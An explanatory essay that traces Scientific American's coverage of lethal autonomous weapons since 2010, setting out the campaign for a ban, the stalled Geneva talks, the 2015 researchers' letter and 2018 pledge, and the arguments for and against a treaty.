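# Scientific American on lethal autonomous weapons and the call to ban them

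## The weapons, the campaign against them and what the magazine published

Lethal autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners against them call them killer robots. Scientific American, the US popular-science magazine, has covered them since 2010, and its editors have twice called for an international ban, in *Terminate the Terminators* (July 2010) and *Don’t Let Robots Pull the Trigger* (March 2019).

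The 2010 editorial appeared before governments had begun talks on these weapons. The editors wanted the International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, to work towards a ban, and they suggested a summit as a starting point. By 2019 a coalition of 89 organisations was pressing for a treaty and diplomats had been meeting in Geneva for years. In that year's editorial, the editors endorsed the campaign and explained why the talks were deadlocked.

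### Singer's feature of 2010

The editors drew on P. W. Singer, then an analyst at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, for their first editorial. *War of the Machines* (Singer, 2010), a feature in the same issue, described how quickly the US military had taken up robots. The ground force that invaded Iraq in 2003 had none. Singer put the number at about 150 by the end of 2004, 2,400 a year later and more than 12,000 by 2010, alongside some 7,000 unmanned aircraft. He expected the machines to take on new shapes and new jobs, and above all to act with less supervision. He feared that they would make wars easier to start, since the US had carried out more than 130 drone strikes in Pakistan without any debate in Congress. He also worried about software faults. In 2007 an antiaircraft cannon in South Africa levelled itself during an exercise and fired in a circle, killing nine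 soldiers.

Singer asked who should answer for such accidents, but only the editors proposed a ban. The editors also seem to have stated one of Singer's figures less cautiously than Singer had. Singer gave estimates of 200 to 1,000 civilian casualties from the strikes in Pakistan; the editors wrote that errant drones had killed "as many as 1,000 civilians" in Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan. Most of the evidence in both pieces concerned aircraft that people flew by remote control. The editors distinguished these from more autonomous weapons, writing that remote-controlled robots were here to stay and that the more serious threat came from machines over which people kept only a last-ditch veto.

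### From remote control to full autonomy

The definition at the head of this section is close to those of Russell (2022), a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Pentagon. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* reports that a 2012 Pentagon document describes weapons that "seek, select and engage targets without intervention by a human operator". Neither definition mentions artificial intelligence, and a weapon can meet both without it. Adam (2024) notes in *Lethal AI weapons are here*, a news report for the journal Nature, that heat-seeking missiles and even pressure-triggered landmines might qualify, depending on how one defines autonomy. Scientific American republished the report as *Lethal AI Weapons Are on the Rise. What’s Next?*

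Governments do not agree on how to define lethal autonomous weapons. Adam cites a 2022 analysis that found at least a dozen definitions. Britain's requires a weapon to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". China's refers to a weapon that learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect, and Germany's includes self-awareness. The choice of definition matters in a negotiation because no army owns a self-aware weapon, so a ban on them would not affect any existing arsenal. Bonnie Docherty, a human rights lawyer at Harvard, told Adam that disarmament negotiators often settle the definition last and can start with a working one.

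A more practical way to classify a weapon is by what people still do when it is used. Most of the scale below comes from Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, in Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*.

Remotely piloted drones are the least autonomous of these weapons. A pilot at a base near Las Vegas watches the video from a Predator, a US military drone, and launches its missile from 7,000 miles away. By 2010 the Predator could take off and land unaided and track 12 targets at once, according to Singer, but a person still decided whether to fire. A weapon that flies a long way without a pilot is not necessarily autonomous either. In September 2019 a swarm of 18 drones and seven cruise missiles struck Saudi oil facilities. Sharkey judged that the drones were probably not fully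 autonomous, because each seems to have flown to preprogrammed coordinates.

Automatic missile defences have seconds to detect a threat, evaluate it and respond, which leaves little time for a person to approve a shot. Israel's Iron Dome shoots down rockets and missiles, the US Phalanx cannon protects warships, and Germany's Mantis gun destroys mortar shells in flight. Singer said the operator of another such system, the Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar gun, has half a second to overrule the machine, and that few operators are willing to. Sharkey nevertheless does not class these systems as fully autonomous, on the grounds that they are local and defensive, do not target humans, and stay off until people switch them on in an emergency.

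Once someone switches on such a gun, it selects and attacks targets by itself, so excluding it seems generous under the bare definition. It differs from the weapons campaigners want to ban because it targets incoming shells rather than people, and campaigners accept that distinction. Scientific American's editors explained in 2019 that the proposed ban would cover offensive weapons and exempt antimissile systems. The editors had not made this distinction in 2010.

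Loitering munitions are a borderline case of autonomous weapons. These explosive drones circle an area until they find a target, then dive into it. Armies launch Israel's Harpy and Harop ahead of an air attack to clear antiaircraft defences. The drone searches for radar signals, and its software sorts friendly from hostile ones. It then dives on a hostile source, which is presumed to be attached to an antiaircraft battery, without anyone approving that particular target. Adam describes current models as slow and fairly crude, often the size of a model aircraft, with a range of up to 50 kilometres and a cost of about $50,000 each. Their software compares optical, infrared or radio readings with stored profiles of tanks, armoured vehicles, radar systems and human beings.

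According to Sharkey, a fully autonomous weapon finds, tracks, selects and attacks its targets without human supervision. One person might launch hundreds of armed drones that coordinate with each other. After that, the person could at best watch, and abort the attack if the radio link still worked. Sharkey wrote in February 2020 that such weapons might already be operating, and pointed to Turkey's plan to use small four-rotor Kargu drones against Syrian forces.

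Real weapons can move along this scale. Semafor's *Autonomous weapons need more guardrails as AI takes hold*, from October 2025, describes a drone that a pilot flies by remote control and switches to autonomous mode after picking a target, so that jamming cannot stop it. A human still chooses the target, but having the drone find its own would mainly require a change in software. The editors had warned in 2010 that full autonomy was only a software upgrade away.

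Because the hardware settles so little, campaigners demand "meaningful human control", which means that a person with enough information and time decides on each attack and can stop it. They include the word "meaningful" because the looser phrase "human in the loop", Adam found, can mean either that a person checks each target by eye and may call off the strike, or only that someone entered a description of the target before launch. The US government prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Sharkey complained could mean no human control at all.

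### The campaign and the talks in Geneva

Organised opposition started among academics in 2009, when Sharkey and three others founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). ICRAC later formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots with Human Rights Watch and other non-governmental organisations. The Campaign, launched in 2013 and now called Stop Killer Robots, calls for a legally binding treaty against weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control.

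The Campaign grew quickly. In *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Peter Asaro put its size at 54 organisations from 25 countries in August 2015. The magazine's editors counted 89 from 50 countries in 2019, and Sharkey counted 130 from 60 in 2020. Asaro and Sharkey both co-founded ICRAC, so two of the three counts come from inside the movement. In 2010 the editors had urged scientists to take up the issue as the Pugwash movement had taken up nuclear arms. By 2015, Asaro reported, the Pugwash Conferences sat on the Campaign's steering committee.

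The Campaign has done most of its lobbying at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, in force since 1983, under which states restrict weapons they consider excessively harmful, such as incendiary devices and blinding lasers. Sharkey put its membership at 125 nations. They adopt new rules only by consensus, so a single government can block a text that all the others support. By Sharkey's tally for early 2020, 30 nations wanted an outright ban and most of the rest wanted rules to keep humans responsible for the decision to attack, but a handful led by the US, Russia, Israel and Australia held up both.

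Accounts differ on when the talks began. The editors wrote in 2019 that the CCW had debated the matter since 2013, and Adam gives the same year, while Russell dates the UN discussions from 2014. The member states agreed in November 2013 to take up the subject, but their experts first met in May 2014, so "debated since 2013" is early by about half a year. Human Rights Watch (2015) describes an April 2015 gathering of diplomats and military experts from more than 90 countries as the second meeting, which is consistent with a first meeting in 2014.

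Those early meetings were for discussion only. The states then set up a more formal body, a group of governmental experts, but it had not produced a treaty text by the time of the 2019 editorial. The editors blamed opposition from the US, Russia and a few others for the failure even to begin drafting a ban, and reported that the Campaign was thinking of pursuing one outside the CCW. Governments that wanted to prohibit landmines and cluster munitions had already negotiated treaties outside the convention, where objectors had no veto. Such treaties do not bind states that don't join, however. The CCW talks continued after 2019, but after a decade of them the Arms Control Association's *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* still found few concrete outcomes.

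### The coverage

The editors took a position in the magazine's own name only in the two editorials. The other pieces carry different degrees of endorsement. Singer and Sharkey wrote long features as outside experts, and Asaro wrote for SA Forum, a series of invited essays. An invitation means the editors thought an argument was worth printing, but not necessarily that they agreed with it.

Opinion pieces reflect the magazine's own position less directly. The magazine labelled Marijan's *AI-Influenced Weapons Need Better Regulation* (2022) as opinion. In the summer of 2024 it published two more opinion pieces, Tamlyn Hunt's *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?* and Graham-Shaw's *We Cannot Cede Control of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence*, a first-hand account of a conference in Vienna. Both end with a notice that the views are not necessarily the magazine's. Guarino (2024)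 listed Hunt's piece in *Tech*, the magazine's technology newsletter, on June 18 and Graham-Shaw's on July 9. Larry Greenemeier's *Idea Festival speaker*, a post on the magazine's former blog network about a talk by Singer, carries a similar notice, although Greenemeier was an editor at the magazine.

The news reporting is thinner. Intagliata's podcast episode *Should Robots Have a License to Kill?* covered a session at a scientific meeting and quoted no opponent of a treaty; two of the three speakers, Asaro and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, were campaigners. Adam's report gives more room to the possible military and humanitarian advantages, but Scientific American reprinted it from Nature. The most recent piece, Deni Ellis Béchard's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, covers Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous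 weapons. It also quotes Asaro as an expert. A 2026 notice of the same title from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, dates the article to February 21, 2026.

| Date | Author | Affiliation at the time | Genre | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | Singer | Brookings Institution | Feature | Warns of easier wars; proposes no ban |
| July 2010 | Editors, Scientific American | The magazine | Editorial | For a ban |
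| About 2010 | Greenemeier | The magazine | Blog post | Relays Singer's concerns |
| August 2015 | Asaro | ICRAC | Invited essay | For a ban |
| February 2019 | Intagliata | The magazine's podcast | News podcast | Reports calls for a treaty |
| March 2019 | Editors, Scientific American | The magazine | Editorial | For a ban on offensive systems |
| February 2020 | Sharkey | University of Sheffield; ICRAC | Feature | For a binding treaty |
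| March 2022 | Marijan | Project Ploughshares, a peace research group | Opinion | For better regulation |
| April 2024 | Adam | Science journalist | News report, reprinted from Nature | Sets out both sides |
| June 2024 | Hunt | University of California, Santa Barbara | Opinion | For laws to keep humans in nuclear decisions |
| July 2024 | Graham-Shaw | UN reporter for a Japanese media organisation | Opinion | For international rules on use, at least |
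| February 2026 | Béchard | The magazine | News report | Reports the dispute; takes no side |

The demands changed over the years. Up to 2020, most writers who wanted action wanted the weapons banned before armies had them. Marijan's 2022 article was headlined as a call for better regulation. In 2024, Graham-Shaw cited reports of fully autonomous drones in Ukraine and was unsure whether anyone could still stall the development of deadlier weapons. Graham-Shaw argued that governments should at least agree on rules for their use.

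## The case for a ban, as the magazine and its contributors made it

Peter Asaro's August 2015 essay contains most of the arguments for a ban that Scientific American printed. The two editorials and Sharkey's feature add others. Better technology would weaken the arguments that assume the weapons will work badly, but other arguments assume they will work well.

### Mistakes, blame and the decision to kill

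The law of war sets two tests for anyone who picks a target. Distinction (Asaro calls it discrimination) means attacking fighters and not civilians. Proportionality means the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain. Asaro doubted that algorithms could tell civilians from fighters in a complex conflict, and thought even advanced ones would understand too little of a situation to judge whether force was proportionate. In 2019 the editors of Scientific American similarly argued that the AI of the day could not work out people's intentions or generalise from past experience in the chaos of war, so it would miss the small cues in behaviour that mark someone as a civilian.

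In Scientific American in 2020, Sharkey also raised the risk that an enemy could deliberately deceive autonomous weapons. Researchers had found that a few dots or lines on a stop sign, too subtle for people to notice, could make a self-driving car ignore it. Sharkey imagined an enemy using similar tricks to make a weapon mistake a hot dog stand for a tank.

Recognising a fighter is partly a matter of perception, which machines are getting better at, so the editors' claim about "existing AI" could go out of date. Proportionality looks harder to automate because it means weighing lives against a military gain. Russell, who addressed the Geneva talks as an AI expert in 2015, came to think that the campaign's focus on accidental targeting was a strategic mistake. He argued that even an accurate weapon could raise the civilian death toll if armies used it more often or in less clear-cut settings.

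The argument about blame depends less on accuracy. In 2010 Scientific American's editors asked who should answer when a Predator's missile hits the wrong target: the field commander, the remote pilot, or a software engineer whose error caused the misfire. All of them took part in the strike, so the difficulty is dividing the blame. Asaro described a harder case, which he called an accountability gap. He argued that if the people who activate a weapon do not know which targets it might select and cannot predict its effects, nobody can be held responsible for the deaths. Defenders of the weapons dispute that conclusion. The pledge that AI researchers signed in 2018 also rested partly on this worry, since its signatories objected to life-taking decisions for which "others – or nobody – will be culpable".

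Asaro's moral objection would stand even if the machines made no mistakes and courts always found someone to blame. Asaro asked what a human life is worth if people let machines decide who lives and who dies. The 2010 editorial had tied the same intuition to law, arguing that a machine that decides for itself whom to shoot violates the "human" part of international humanitarian law, which recognises that some weapons are too abhorrent to keep. In 2024 Graham-Shaw objected that a machine cannot feel and so can never make a "true human judgement".

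No advance in technology resolves this objection, but a government that does not share the intuition has little reason to accept it. Russell didn't expect morality and honour alone to persuade the governments that mattered, especially as each distrusted the others' morality.

### Why weapons that work could be worse

Autonomous weapons would put fewer of their owner's soldiers at risk, which Asaro expected to make going to war politically easier and so lead to more wars. Rivals would also race to build the weapons, and hackers might turn them against their owners or civilians. Asaro gave no figures for any of this. The nearest evidence in the magazine is Singer's report of drone strikes in Pakistan that Congress never debated, which covers only one campaign, fought with remotely piloted aircraft.

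Other evidence also points to an arms race. The 2019 editorial reported that the US planned to invest $18 billion in autonomous systems from 2016 to 2020. It also described a machine gun with a neural network to make "shoot/no-shoot" decisions, which Russia's Kalashnikov Group announced in 2017. Sharkey dated the start of the race to the mid-2000s, when the Pentagon signalled that it wanted autonomous weapons for every branch of the armed forces. He blamed contractors' hopes of profit as well as commanders' fear of falling behind. By 2020 a Chinese state company had tested a group of 200 fixed-wing drones.

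The editors drew on Russell's suggestion that one person could launch enough "antipersonnel micro robots" to kill many thousands. They added that small nations or terrorists with little money or expertise might use such swarms, perhaps made with 3-D printed parts. In support, they cited a 2016 Pentagon demonstration of more than 100 unarmed micro drones.

In *Robots in war*, Russell (2016) called a weapon scalable if its owner can do more damage simply by having more of it. A million Kalashnikov rifles are not scalable, because they need a million soldiers to carry them and something like a whole state to support the soldiers. A million autonomous weapons need only a few people to acquire and program them. In 2022 Russell described a speculative version, a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish that carries three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. A shipping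 container could hold a million of them.

A swarm could also select its victims, such as all the males aged 12 to 60 in a city. This is compatible with the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from fighters, because someone planning a massacre needs only a crude category and can tolerate many errors. The swarm argument gets stronger as the technology improves. It did not persuade everyone who wanted a ban. Mark Gubrud of the University of North Carolina, who signed the 2015 open letter, told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the main danger was the superpowers' stockpiles, and dismissed the threat from small actors.

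In 2010 the editors had also appealed to readers who cared mainly about American power. In their view, a country that supports the laws of war is looking after itself rather than being charitable. The spread of chemical and biological weapons would have reduced American power, and the editors thought the same was true of robots, which give weaker opponents a cheap way to offset conventional strength. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, was already deploying robots. Since the US might not always lead in the technology, the editors advised it to negotiate restrictions while it did.

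Russell made a version of this argument to diplomats in Geneva in 2015. It had a precedent in President Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons in 1969, after he became convinced that they would ultimately reduce American security. By Russell's account, the talk pleased the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela and annoyed the Americans and the British, who he suspected wanted to keep their military superiority. This reception is hard to reconcile with the argument, because if cheap robots favour the weaker side, Cuba and Venezuela should have been less eager to ban them, though they may have expected the US to stay ahead.

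### The open letter of 2015 and the pledge of 2018

The open letter that prompted Asaro's essay was Russell's idea, according to GBH (2015), the Boston public broadcaster. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organised the letter and released it at an AI conference in Buenos Aires in late July 2015. The signatories asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Their description of these weapons excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones.

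The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) based its case almost entirely on the danger of an arms race. It said autonomous weapons would be feasible within years, and that if any major power pushed ahead, a global race was "virtually inevitable". Because the weapons need no costly or rare materials, it warned, they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market. The signatories did not argue that machines would confuse civilians with fighters, and they said nothing about accountability. They also worried that a public backlash against AI weapons could harm their own field and deprive society of AI's benefits.

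About 1,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed the letter when it was released. A day or so later Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 researchers and over 11,000 other people. About a week after the release Asaro put the total at more than 17,000 and described the signatories as a large group of "those who know the most about AI and robotics". That was true of the first 1,500, but most later signatories came from outside the field. A copy of the letter circulated by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists 20,171 signatories, of whom 2,981 (about 15%) were researchers. In 2022 Russell counted 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others, and the total on the Future of Life Institute's page has since reached 34,378.

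Asaro's essay appeared in the week of the 70th anniversary of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and it compared the 2015 letter to an earlier one about nuclear weapons. In 1955, Albert Einstein, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and nine others had published a letter calling for global action on nuclear arms. They observed that the people who knew most about the weapons were the most pessimistic about them. Asaro thought the 2015 letter was significant because its signatories were experts too. He also borrowed the older letter's account of an arms race, in which each state pursues a short-term advantage at the expense of everyone's long-term interest, including its own. The 1955 signatories had urged people to stop asking how their own side could win and ask instead how to prevent a contest that would be disastrous for all.

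The parallel works best on feasibility, which AI researchers understand better than other people. Their training gives them less authority on whether warlords will buy the weapons or whether a treaty would hold. The timing also differed, since Einstein and his co-signatories wrote after two cities had been destroyed, while Asaro hoped to act before any comparable attack. The 1955 letter also did not get rid of nuclear weapons. Graham-Shaw acknowledged this in 2024, after hearing Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, tell a conference in Vienna that this was "the 'Oppenheimer moment' of our generation". Graham-Shaw took the persistence of nuclear weapons, eight decades after J. Robert Oppenheimer helped to build them, as a reason to legislate on autonomous weapons at once. The signatories of 2015 cited the bans on chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers and nuclear weapons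 in space as treaties that had worked.

Signing the letter committed people only to supporting a ban. Russell told Communications of the ACM that a signatory could in theory work on AI weapons, for example to defend a country against a larger enemy's AI attack, and still argue for a treaty. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who announced the letter with Russell, said they had deliberately left "autonomous" imprecise to give diplomats room to negotiate.

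The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* of July 2018 went further, committing signatories to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons. Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, counted over 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals at the launch. By the time of the 2019 editorial, 244 organisations and 3,187 individuals had signed. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation and Elon Musk as an individual.

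Musk had signed the 2015 letter too. In February 2026, Manson reported in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* that SpaceX and xAI, both Musk companies, had entered a $100 million competition for software that turns voice commands into instructions for drone swarms. A defence official had indicated that the drones would be for offensive use, and the Pentagon's plan for the later stages runs from "target-related awareness and sharing" to "launch to termination". Russell read the letter as leaving some room for such work, but the pledge rules it out if the swarms end up choosing and attacking people by themselves.

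### Secret algorithms in combat

Sharkey's most distinctive argument is that no one "knows or can know" what would happen when the autonomous weapons of two enemies meet. Each side has to keep its combat algorithm secret so that the enemy can't prepare countermeasures, and neither can therefore rehearse the encounter. A 2012 Pentagon directive lists many hazards of autonomous weapons, from coding glitches to enemy countermeasures, but by Sharkey's account it omits this one. Russell gave another reason for the unpredictability. A predictable weapon will lose to one that adapts, so designers have to make their weapons adaptable, which makes them hard for their owners to control.

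Sharkey's example comes from Amazon, where two booksellers, bordeebook and profnath, were offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly* in April 2011. The out-of-print work on developmental biology usually sold for around $50. The booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other, and Sharkey wrote that "within a week" bordeebook's price was $23,698,655.93 plus $3.99 shipping.

The biologist Michael Eisen, whose laboratory wanted a copy, had watched the climb and worked out both rules. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, explained that once a day profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, to be very slightly cheaper. Some hours later bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and needed the margin to buy a copy if someone ordered one. A full round multiplied the price by

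0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684,

a rise of nearly 27% a day. The number of rounds *n* needed to get from $50 to the peak follows from

50 × 1.2684ⁿ = 23,698,655.93, so *n* = ln(473,973) / ln(1.2684) ≈ 55.

If the programs kept to these rules and this pace throughout, the climb took almost eight weeks. A $50 book would have reached only about $264 in one week. Eisen first saw the page when profnath was asking $1,730,045.91, ten rounds before the peak. He wrote that the pattern then "continued perfectly for the next week", which may be where Sharkey got his figure of one week.

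The example shows that two rules, each reasonable for the seller who chose it, can combine into a loop that neither seller intended and that continues until a person intervenes. It does not show programs acting too fast for their owners, who had weeks to look at the price and didn't. Something similar could happen between weapons, and a reader who commented on the summary by Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, had already hoped that it would not.

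The example does not show unpredictability, though, which was Sharkey's main point. After watching for a few days, Eisen could predict the next price to five significant digits. The price kept rising because the two multipliers multiplied to more than 1 and neither program had an upper limit, not because the sellers were ignorant of each other's strategies, as Sharkey claimed. A limit would have stopped the rise even if both strategies had stayed secret. Russell's point about adaptation supports the claim about weapons better than the bookseller example does. The harm is also very different, because the pricing episode ended when profnath cut its price to $106.23 on April 19, whereas nobody can undo a missile strike.

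Sharkey also imagined such an encounter in 2040. Thousands of autonomous tanks stand on Russia's border with Europe. A sensor fault makes one shoot down an airliner, and the rest advance. NATO's autonomous weapons respond in less than ten seconds, and within three minutes hundreds of jets are fighting over cities. Jamming has cut off the commanders on both sides. After 22 minutes the tanks are nearing Helsinki, Kyiv and Tbilisi, and leaders who cannot work out how the war began are close to using nuclear weapons.

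Besides secret algorithms, the scenario assumes that governments allow tanks to cross a border without human approval and build weapons that keep fighting after they lose contact. The second assumption is fairly plausible, since armies want autonomy partly to resist jamming. It would be extraordinary for a government to allow the first, and a rule requiring a person to approve any crossing would prevent the invasion even if the airliner were lost.

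### What to ban, and who should ban it

The proposals in the magazine differed in what they covered and in who was to adopt them.

| Date | Source | What it proposed | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | Scientific American, editorial | A ban on autonomous robots that kill, and a hold on further development | A summit, with the Red Cross working towards the ban |
| August 2015 | Scientific American, Asaro's essay | A ban on development and use | The CCW |
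| February 2019 | Intagliata, quoting Asaro | Meaningful human control over targeting in all weapons | A new international treaty |
| March 2019 | Scientific American, editorial | A ban on offensive weapons | The CCW, or a group of willing states outside it |
| February 2020 | Scientific American, Sharkey's feature | A ban on development, production and use, with human control of all weapons | The CCW |
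| July 2024 | Graham-Shaw | Laws and treaties, with rules on use as a minimum | No single forum |

On the podcast Asaro said that campaigners wanted a general requirement that people control the targeting and firing of every weapon, and were not really lobbying for a "complete ban on some specific technical capability". Such a requirement avoids the need to define a banned class of machines, a definition governments have failed to agree on. But taken literally it would also cover the automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and the editors exempted those guns a month later. To keep them, negotiators would have to write in an exception or accept that switching one on in an emergency counts as human control.

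The editors saw value in a ban even without the major powers. They expected that a treaty with clear compliance requirements would stigmatise the weapons and help keep them out of arsenals.

### The poll

Campaigners also claimed public support. Mary Wareham, the Campaign's coordinator, said on the podcast that public opposition to these weapons was growing. Intagliata reported that 61% of adults polled in 26 countries opposed them, up from 56% two years earlier. Walsh, the episode's third speaker and an organiser of both the letter and the pledge, also wanted a treaty.

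The Campaign had commissioned the poll. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of…* (2019) describes an online survey of 18,795 adults in late 2018. Ipsos told respondents that the weapons would select and attack targets "without human intervention" and asked how they felt about the weapons' use in war. It did not mention any possible military or humanitarian benefit or ask about a treaty. Among respondents, 22% were in favour and 17% were unsure.

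Opposition ranged from 37% in India, where half of those polled supported the weapons, to 78% in Turkey, where the Kargu drone is made. It was 52% in the US and 59% in Russia. Ipsos did not consider its samples in ten of the countries, including India, Turkey and Russia, nationally representative, because internet users there tend to be better off than the population as a whole.

The reported rise in opposition is weaker evidence than the overall level. Human Rights Watch (2019) notes that the earlier survey covered 23 countries, so some of the five-point difference may reflect the change in countries. Ipsos repeated the survey in 28 countries two years later, and its *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) again put opposition at 61%.

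Opponents in the 2018 survey could choose several reasons for their opposition. Two thirds said that machines should not be allowed to kill, 54% said that the weapons would be unaccountable, and 45% were worried about technical failures.

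## The case against a ban, and where the two sides part

Scientific American does not appear to have published an essay arguing against a ban. It has presented the case against one mostly in articles by people who rejected it. The editors gave that case three sentences in their 2019 editorial, and Sharkey quoted an army official mainly to disagree. Adam's 2024 report covers it most fully.

### What armies hope to gain

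Scientific American's editors wrote that military planners expected the weapons to bring "a detached precision" to war and to reduce casualties by leaving the machines to fight each other. Some of the researchers in Adam's report also think AI-assisted weapons could be more accurate than human-guided ones, and so kill fewer civilians and destroy fewer homes. Russell dismissed the idea that robot armies would spare human lives. If that worked, he wrote in Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, countries could settle their wars by playing tiddlywinks. In his view, wars end when one side can no longer bear the death and destruction. This is a good argument against the hope of bloodless war, but it does not address the claim about precision.

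Machines also react faster than people. Sharkey's feature in Scientific American quotes Bruce Jette, a US Army acquisitions officer, on a targeting system for tanks: "It's a lot faster than me." Adam mentions an AI model that beat an experienced F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights in 2020. Two years later, Chinese military researchers said that an AI-powered drone had got onto the tail of an aircraft flown by remote control. Both results are evidence of skill at flying but poor evidence of skill at choosing targets, because the only other aircraft in a duel is the enemy. Zak Kallenborn, a security researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Adam it was unclear what strategic advantage AI weapons offer, especially if both sides have them.

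The most practical advantage of autonomous weapons is resistance to jamming. An autonomous drone can keep operating when the enemy blocks the radio link that a remotely piloted drone depends on. The enemy also can't trace a signal back to a pilot and attack the pilot's location. A former Pentagon official wrote in War on the Rocks that the war in Ukraine had shown that AI-enabled weapons are necessary for this reason.

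Adam also reports the argument that such weapons could help vulnerable nations and groups defend themselves. This argument and the campaigners' worry about warlords and terrorists both start from the fact that the weapons are cheap, and both can be right. A treaty that denied the weapons to everyone else would also have to deny them to a small country facing invasion, and the campaigners who wrote for the magazine did not dwell on that consequence.

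### The American position

The US government has argued that a treaty is unnecessary because its own policy already keeps people in control. The Pentagon issued that policy as a directive in November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch called for a ban. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to Duck of Minerva (2012), a blog on world politics.

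The wording does not require anyone to approve each target. According to the former official in War on the Rocks, advocacy groups wrongly thought the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside it wrongly believed the directive prohibited autonomous weapons. A revision in 2023 strengthened testing and review but kept the phrase about human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive still covered only the Department of Defense, leaving out the Central Intelligence Agency, which has taken an active part in drone strikes. The editors therefore gave the government too much credit in 2019 when they wrote that US policy "already stipulates that military personnel retain control".

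The US also argued that premature regulation could hold back AI research. This argument has some force against a ban on developing the weapons, since civilian products use the same image recognition, but much less against a ban on using them.

The US government has favoured voluntary measures instead. It proposed a non-binding code of conduct in 2021, and in March 2024 it hosted the first plenary meeting of countries that back a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, defended a similar approach in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Mako thought adversaries might ignore or evade a total ban, and wanted the US to push for international standards on testing, evaluation and accountability. But a government willing to break a treaty would presumably break a voluntary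 standard too, so this argument favours modest rules only if more governments would accept them.

### Robots without fear or anger

Outside Scientific American, the strongest moral case for the weapons came from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argued that robots could come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though he did not expect them to behave perfectly. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target, even if it is destroyed as a result. Its designers can leave out the fear and anger that drive soldiers to commit crimes. It could also combine information from more sensors than a person can follow.

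Arkin based the human side of the comparison on a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines thought that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect.

These figures are a good reason not to idealise human judgement, but they don't cover robots. Mistreatment in the survey meant needlessly damaging property, or hitting or kicking someone, which is more relevant to a robot on patrol than to an exploding drone. Part of the benefit also doesn't require autonomy, because a drone pilot in Nevada has no need to shoot first in self-defence either. Arkin did worry, though, that such distance leads to "numbed killing".

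Arkin and Sharkey both base their arguments on the same human weakness: under stress, people ignore information that contradicts what they already believe. Arkin names this as a likely factor when the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He concluded that machines without this habit might decide better. Sharkey wrote that people need at least a minute to avoid such errors and concluded that weapons should give them that time. Sharkey's remedy is available now but is useless against an incoming missile, while Arkin's depends on machines he had not yet built.

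Arkin acknowledged that it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed. His list of "daunting problems" included telling fighters from civilians and making clear who is responsible, which are two of Asaro's main objections. Arkin disagreed with the campaign largely about timing. In IEEE Spectrum he criticised Human Rights Watch for demanding a ban before research had established whether robots could protect civilians better, and in a counterpoint in Communications of the ACM's *The Case For Banning Killer Robots* he insisted that he was not "Pro" these weapons. But if the research has to come first, armies should wait for it too, and his argument doesn't require them to.

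### Prohibit some uses, regulate others

Marijan, writing in the magazine just after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, wanted governments to prohibit the weapons in some cases and regulate them in others. Marijan feared that an army doing badly would use systems that were not ready, citing Russia's KUB-BLA, a loitering munition that can identify targets using AI. The essay called for shared standards and transparency but did not specify which uses should be prohibited and which regulated.

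Marijan's position lies between a total ban and no treaty, but it is not really a compromise between the two camps. Human Rights Watch reported that by 2023 most states engaged on the issue, as well as the Red Cross, wanted a binding treaty that combined prohibitions with regulations. The US resisted that too. Marijan said the US, India and Israel were fighting regulation, and accused Russia of thwarting a UN meeting by complaining that sanctions kept its diplomats from taking part properly.

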